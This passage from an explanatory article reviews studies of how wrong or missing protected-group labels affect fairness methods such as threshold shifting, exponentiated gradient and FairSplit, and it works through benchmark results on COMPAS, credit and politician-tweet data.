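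The benchmark didn't include Hardt and colleagues' linear program, so we can't infer much about it from the poor results of the two post-processing methods. Calibrated equalized odds changes some predictions at random while trying to keep the scores calibrated. When the groups' outcome rates differ, calibrated scores generally can't equalize both true and false positive rates, so the method can miss equalized odds even with perfect records. Among people close to the cut-off, reject-option classification gives the favourable decision to those recorded as women and the unfavourable one to those recorded as men. The fairness of the result depends on the width of the band the designer chooses around the cut-off.

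Both methods also received flipped records at decision time, while exponentiated gradient needed the records only for training. This disadvantage doesn't explain the results, because both methods were the least fair even before any records were flipped. At a flip rate of 0.5, reject-option classification treats women and men near the cut-off alike, on average, and it was still unfair on all four data sets. The scores or the choice of cut-off and band seem more likely causes. Cruz and Hardt found that, with correct records and equally good scores, threshold shifting matched or beat every other method they tested.

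### Groups guessed from tweets

A later benchmark, *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025), does include group-specific thresholds of the 2016 kind. Its six methods also include exponentiated gradient and sample reweighting. The benchmark measures fairness as the ratio between the true groups' rates of favourable predictions. The researchers randomly changed the recorded groups in COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit card data to simulate group predictors of different accuracy. They gave the simulated predictions to methods that needed the group at decision time.

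Threshold shifting was the fairest method when more than 90% of the group records were right. When 70% to 80% were right, all six methods performed similarly. Threshold shifting and resampling, which changes how often people from each group appear in the training data, lost the most fairness when the accuracy of the records fell to 75%. The disparate impact remover, which makes the groups' feature distributions more alike, lost the least.

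The fairness of threshold shifting fell until half the records were wrong, then rose and was high again when all of them were wrong, as expected from the symmetry between the groups. Exponentiated gradient and three other methods kept getting less fair as the accuracy of the records fell below 50%. This is as puzzling as the earlier result for logistic regression, but it matters little in practice, because a lender whose predictor of group membership was wrong more than half the time could swap its answers.

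The third data set contained 736 US politicians, and the task was to predict their party from their tweets. Three existing models guessed each politician's sex, the best with a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, and all were more accurate for men. Without any correction, the ratio between the sexes was 0.52. Exponentiated gradient raised it to 0.73, the best result with guessed sex but still below four fifths. Threshold shifting with true sex reached 0.94. These figures are imprecise because the test set had only about 147 people.

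All six methods were fairer than no correction on all three data sets when about 75% of the group records were correct. The study recommends using predicted groups only at or above that accuracy. This is too optimistic as a general rule because the simulated errors were random within each group, even when their frequency differed between groups. A predictor that is right for 75% of people can still do harm if its mistakes are related to the decisions, as Awasthi and colleagues showed with far fewer errors.

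### Missing labels do less harm than wrong ones

The *FairSplit* experiment of October 2026, in which flipped group labels cancelled the effect of a fairness penalty, also tested missing group labels. The method divides a neural network's internal features into two parts. It uses one part for predictions and penalizes any statistical dependence between that part and the group. The other part absorbs information about the group. The task was to predict which celebrities people had labelled attractive, with sex as the protected attribute. The experiment still used celebrities with missing sex labels to train the prediction, but left them out of the fairness terms.

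| Share of group labels affected | Gap if missing | Gap if flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 10% | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% | 28.0 | 53.1 |
| 50% | 36.7 | 54.0 |
| 70% | 46.5 | – |

The demographic parity gap was 52.8 percentage points with no fairness method and 53.4 when the researchers shuffled all the group labels, so the improvement came from the group data. The gap was smaller with 70% of the labels missing than with 30% of them wrong.

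These figures can help a lender decide whether to guess missing labels. Suppose 30% of people haven't stated their sex. If the lender's guesses are right two thirds of the time, 10% of all labels will be wrong, and the table suggests a gap of about 28 points, roughly the same as if the lender left the blanks alone. Guessing would help only if it were right more than two thirds of the time. This comparison assumes that the blanks are random, which they seldom are.

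The damage from flipped labels may also depend partly on the settings, all of which the researchers kept fixed. Random flips multiply the measured dependence by (1 − 2p)², where p is the flip rate, so at a 30% flip rate the penalty has only 16% of its normal strength. A lender that knew the flip rate could compensate by making the penalty about six times as large, but this would also magnify sampling error.

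### Records that make a model look fair

In *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, Vargas and Delgadillo (2026) show how noisy data can mislead an auditor. They trained three ordinary classifiers, without fairness methods, on four data sets after flipping up to 40% of the values for the outcome, the protected attribute or both. Their fairness measure averages the absolute differences in true and false positive rates, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel out.

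Flipping the protected attribute left accuracy almost unchanged and slightly lowered the measured disparity on three data sets. Flipping outcomes usually reduced accuracy, and flipping both had about the same effect as flipping outcomes alone. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that noise may make a model appear fairer than it is. They flipped the data before splitting off the test set, so under the scaling rule for random errors, the measured disparity would fall even if the decisions stayed the same.

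The exception was a German credit data set with 1,000 people, where the measured disparity hardly changed. Chance could explain this, because the test set has about 60 people with bad credit. Even if half are men and half are women, the difference in false positive rates has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the average absolute difference can stay well above zero when the groups' true rates are equal.

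In both studies, as in Ghosh and colleagues' work, accuracy was a poor warning sign. Ordinary classifiers stayed about as accurate when their group records were wrong, and in *FairSplit*'s test accuracy rose as flipped labels weakened the fairness penalty. The studies differ on how quickly fairness suffers. The 2025 benchmark still found a fairness improvement with a quarter of the records wrong, whereas *FairSplit* had lost all of its improvement at 30%. Both studies started with larger disparities than the ordinary classifiers had on the law-school and diabetes data, so they better test whether a method can use faulty records.
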